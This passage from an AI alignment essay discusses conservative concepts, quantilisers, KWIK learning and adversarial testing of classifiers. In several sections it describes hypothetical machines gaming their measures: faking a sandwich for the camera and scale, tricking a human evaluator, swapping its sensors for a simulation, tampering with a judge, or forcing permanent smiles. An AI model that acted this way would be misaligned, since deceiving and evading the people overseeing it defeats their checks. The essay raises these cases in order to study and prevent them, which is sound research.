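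Retraining may even hide the danger. If a region makes up one millionth of the data, 99% of training sets of 10,000 examples will contain nothing from it, so a generator that copies its data will probably lose the region in the first round. The final generator then looks safe, but a classifier outside the loop still accepts everything it accepted before, and an optimiser searching for inputs the classifier accepts could find the dangerous region.

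Some methods fall between sampling and full optimisation. Taylor and colleagues describe a quantiliser, which picks at random from, say, the top 1% of possible actions, ranked by their chance of success. Even if every dangerous action is in that top 1%, picking from it makes a dangerous action at most 100 times as likely as ordinary sampling would. In general,

chance of a dangerous choice ≤ p / q,

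where p is the danger's probability under ordinary sampling and q is the fraction the quantiliser picks from. With p at one in a million and q at 1%, the risk is at most 1 in 10,000. If q is also one in a million, the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing.

Harmless samples are therefore useful evidence about mild optimisation. If 100,000 outputs from one generator are all harmless, a quantiliser that picks from its top 1% has at most about a 0.3% risk of harm per choice, with 95% confidence. For the ten-generation loop, that upper bound rises to about 3%, because only 10,000 of the outputs come from the original generator. Taylor and colleagues note that it's hard to find a distribution that is safe to sample from and whose top 1% is also good enough for the task.

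A loop with selection searches a little harder than plain sampling, since even a mild preference can move a concept several standard deviations in six generations. But it searches only in the direction of that preference, and a later optimiser may push the concept in a different direction.

### The same picture of a different burrito

More samples would not help if the danger were invisible in the data. Suppose 1% of the burritos in a set of photographs are poisoned but look exactly like the others. An image generator could copy the photographs perfectly for a hundred generations, and nobody could tell from the outputs whether its concept of a burrito excluded poison. Arbital therefore says that a conservative boundary has to enclose the causes of what a machine observes, such as actual burritos.

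Taylor and colleagues describe a similar problem for a machine that is supposed to put food in a room. It learns from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food. The machine could put a sandwich in the room, or it could hold a printed picture of one in front of the camera, put a rock of the right weight on the scale and trick the person into pressing the button. Its training data don't distinguish these strategies.

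Their suggestion is to start with a state G in which there is certainly a sandwich. The machine summarises each possible state S as a short list of features, φ(S), and scores the state by how close its features are to those of G:

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖².

The score is reliable only if the features are well chosen. Taylor and colleagues propose choosing features that help predict what the machine would observe after various actions. Moving the camera would reveal that the fake sandwich is a paper picture, so it should get different features from a real sandwich and a lower score.

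The machine could defeat this by disconnecting its sensors and plugging in a simulation in which every future observation matches a real sandwich. Taylor and colleagues suggest also requiring that features change only a little from one moment to the next. Suppose the state just before the machine enters the simulation is 10 units from G, and features can move at most 1 unit per step. The first simulated state must then be at least 9 units from G. This blocks a sudden jump, but the features could still reach G over ten steps. Taylor and colleagues say the approach needs more work.

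A loop that passed on chemical measurements as well as photographs could reveal a drift toward poison, but only if its designers had chosen to measure something the poison changed.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, is more optimistic about learning the right causes. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he describes a training set in which images of smiling people have the word "happy" written on them and images of unsmiling people have the word "sad". The machine later learns to change the words, so they no longer match the faces. Armstrong wants it to detect the mismatch and produce several candidate meanings for the original labels, such as one based on faces and another based on words.

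He concedes that an explanation based on appearances always fits the training data best. But he thinks that designers could rule it out fairly easily and that an explanation based on real people's happiness would be among the next best. He calls this a strong belief that he has not proved.

A pure self-consuming loop is a poor way to find such candidates. If faces and words always match in the original images, a faithful generator will keep them matched in every generation, so the next model will never have to distinguish between them. Generation errors might occasionally produce a smiling face labelled "sad", but a developer could make such an image deliberately and test the model on it.

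### When the measure becomes the goal

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligent machine could fix people's faces into permanent smiles even if it had learned exactly which human expressions count as smiles. The designers cared about smiles as a sign of happiness, but the machine could produce the smiles without the happiness.

While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so smiles and happiness occur together. Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) includes the same scenario and notes that the early results would seem to confirm that the method works. Throughout this period, a concept of a smile could be narrow, accurate and stable under retraining.

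Stability can also stop being a good measure if developers train for it. A model might become more stable by memorising its examples or ignoring new ones, and a developer who chose the interval learner whose width changed least would prefer the padded interval to the tightest one. Even if conservatism contributes to stability, choosing the most stable model also selects for everything else that contributes. For example, suppose conservatism and unrelated causes each account for half of the variance in stability, and both follow bell curves. If a developer picks the most stable of many models, on average only half of its lead over the average model will come from conservatism.

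### Could the learner or a better classifier solve this?

Christiano's doubt about separate work on conservatism rests on a distinction between two versions of the burrito problem. In one, which Christiano felt hopeless about, the machine has to extend the idea of a burrito to new objects as its designers intended. In the other, a burrito is whatever a particular judging process would accept given enough time, and the machine only has to avoid mistakes about the verdict.

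An ordinary reward could make the machine cautious in the second version. Suppose it earns 1 for an accepted burrito and 0 for a rejected one. It is 99.9% sure that the judge will accept an ordinary burrito and 80% sure about a strange one, but making the strange one would save ingredients worth 0.05. The expected value is 0.999 for the ordinary burrito and 0.85 for the strange one, so the machine makes the ordinary one even though no one defined a conservative concept.

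This works for mistakes in cases where the machine is uncertain. It doesn't help if the machine is wrongly certain about the strange burrito or if, as Yudkowsky feared, it can tamper with the judge or use a poison the judge can't detect.

Christiano's hope for a modestly more powerful judge depends on checking only a sample. If the judge checks 1% of the burritos, it can use 50 times the maker's resources on each one while adding only 50% to the total resources used. But Christiano also doubted that designers could simply ask such a judge for a verdict, and said the biggest open problem for this approach was finding a strategy that works. Taylor and colleagues give a reason for doubt, which is that some bad behaviour is easier to carry out than to detect. For example, a program can plagiarise a novel, and a much more intelligent reader may not find the source.

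The objection is persuasive about known uncertainty, but most of the difficulty remains with the judge. Experiments could show how often learners become cautious by themselves, though Yudkowsky (2016) worried that such experiments might not settle the disagreement in time. If simple systems misbehaved, optimists could still expect greater predictive power to fix the problem, and even if they were right, the fix might come too late.

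The other objection on Arbital was that conservatism just means avoiding false positives. The commenter who proposed the formula with the hundredfold penalty credited this idea to "Eric and EY", presumably the reader who first raised it and Yudkowsky. But that reader met resistance in the replies, because every classifier is meant to avoid false positives and the description leaves out how a conservative one would do it.

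Yih, Goodman and Hulten (2006) describe spam filters whose developers make false positives rare by setting a strict threshold after training. The training itself treats losing a good email (a false positive) as no worse than receiving spam, so it optimises the filter for the wrong goal. Training that penalises losing good emails more heavily could do better, but neither approach necessarily limits strange cases.

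Suppose a single feature x distinguishes T-shirts from bags. T-shirts follow a bell curve centred on 0 and bags one centred on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the two are equally common, the log-odds that an object is a bag are exactly

4x − 8.

A classifier that accepts anything more likely to be a bag than a T-shirt has its cut-off at x = 2. A stricter one might have its cut-off at 4. Both would accept an object at x = 100, which is unlike any real bag but gets log-odds of 392.

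| Rule | Real bags accepted | T-shirts accepted | Accepts an object at 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x above 2 | 97.7% | 2.3% | Yes |
| x above 4 | 50% | 0.003% | Yes |
| x between 2 and 6 | 95.4% | 2.3% | No |

The stricter cut-off rejects half of all real bags and still accepts the strange object. A larger penalty for false positives would only raise the cut-off further, because the training data contain no objects at 100. The band from 2 to 6 is much more conservative, although it has the same false-positive rate on T-shirts as the first rule.

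### Looking for the mistakes directly

A developer could expose this difference by testing objects unlike those in the training data. If the test objects lie between 10 and 100, both cut-offs accept all of them and the band accepts none.

The same approach works for the number rules. The rule "all odd numbers" never changes in a loop, but it accepts half of the whole numbers from 20 to 99. If no number in that range should count, testing five chosen at random from it would reveal the problem about 97% of the time.

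The unfamiliar cases must come from outside the original data. *Magical Categories* retells an old story, possibly untrue, about a neural network trained to detect camouflaged tanks. It correctly classified 100 photographs that the researchers had held back from training, but did no better than chance on the army's photographs. The researchers' pictures of tanks were all taken on cloudy days and their pictures without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

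We can also check directly whether the model declines to answer when its training data leave the answer open. The commenter who proposed the penalty formula suggested that if conservatism is anything more than avoiding false positives, it is detecting ambiguity. One method for this is "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning. Taylor and colleagues explain that a KWIK learner keeps every rule that still seems plausible, answers only when those rules agree, and otherwise asks a person.

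Suppose the learner is considering "all odd numbers", "odd numbers from 3 to 19" and "primes from 3 to 19". All three include 7, 11, 17 and the original examples, but only the first two include 9, so the learner asks about it. If it may produce only numbers that all three include, its concept is the seven primes, which is close to what Yudkowsky wanted. Taylor and colleagues suggest defining a conservative concept this way, as the set of unambiguous members.

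The result depends on which rules the learner considers. If "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is also plausible, the learner can't produce any new number without asking. With four possible rules, the learner needs at most three questions, because each answer eliminates at least one rule. The guarantee fails if none of the rules is correct. For example, if no rule covers poison, a poisoned burrito could satisfy them all, and the learner would have no reason to ask. Taylor and colleagues noted in 2016 that efficient KWIK methods existed only for simple collections of rules, which did not include neural networks.

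A third check imitates the optimiser, by searching for things the model wrongly accepts.

1. Start with an ordinary accepted example.
2. Change it to make it cheaper, more extreme or less like the training examples, and keep only changes the model accepts.
3. Have people or physical tests establish whether the result really belongs to the concept.
4. Repeat from other starting points and with other search methods, and record how much effort each mistake takes to find.

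This search comes closest to the danger that conservative concepts are meant to prevent. Finding one mistake proves that the boundary is wrong somewhere, but if the search finds none, a more capable optimiser may still succeed. Adding the mistakes to the training data helps, but Taylor and colleagues point out that many models, including neural networks, still make other mistakes, and that people may struggle to label very strange objects correctly.

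Conservatism could have a loophole of this kind. Arbital suggests treating an object as suspicious if it is the only one that both counts as conservative and has the special property the optimiser is looking for. This might catch a uniquely cheap "burrito", but anything the machine plans is special because the machine planned it, so the rule might flag everything. A simpler option is to have the machine report unusual steps to a person before acting, though the person may not recognise the danger.

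A self-consuming loop can supply starting points for these checks. Its later generations may contain distorted objects that the first model rarely produced, and people can label them to see which ones a classifier wrongly accepts. Suppose these wrongly accepted objects make up 0.1% of the first generator's outputs and 1% of the sixth's. Finding 20 of them would require checking about 20,000 outputs from the first generator, or 2,000 from the sixth. Developers can also use the direction of drift to choose which features to search first. If bags lose their handles over several generations, they could search for other things without handles that the classifier still accepts as bags.
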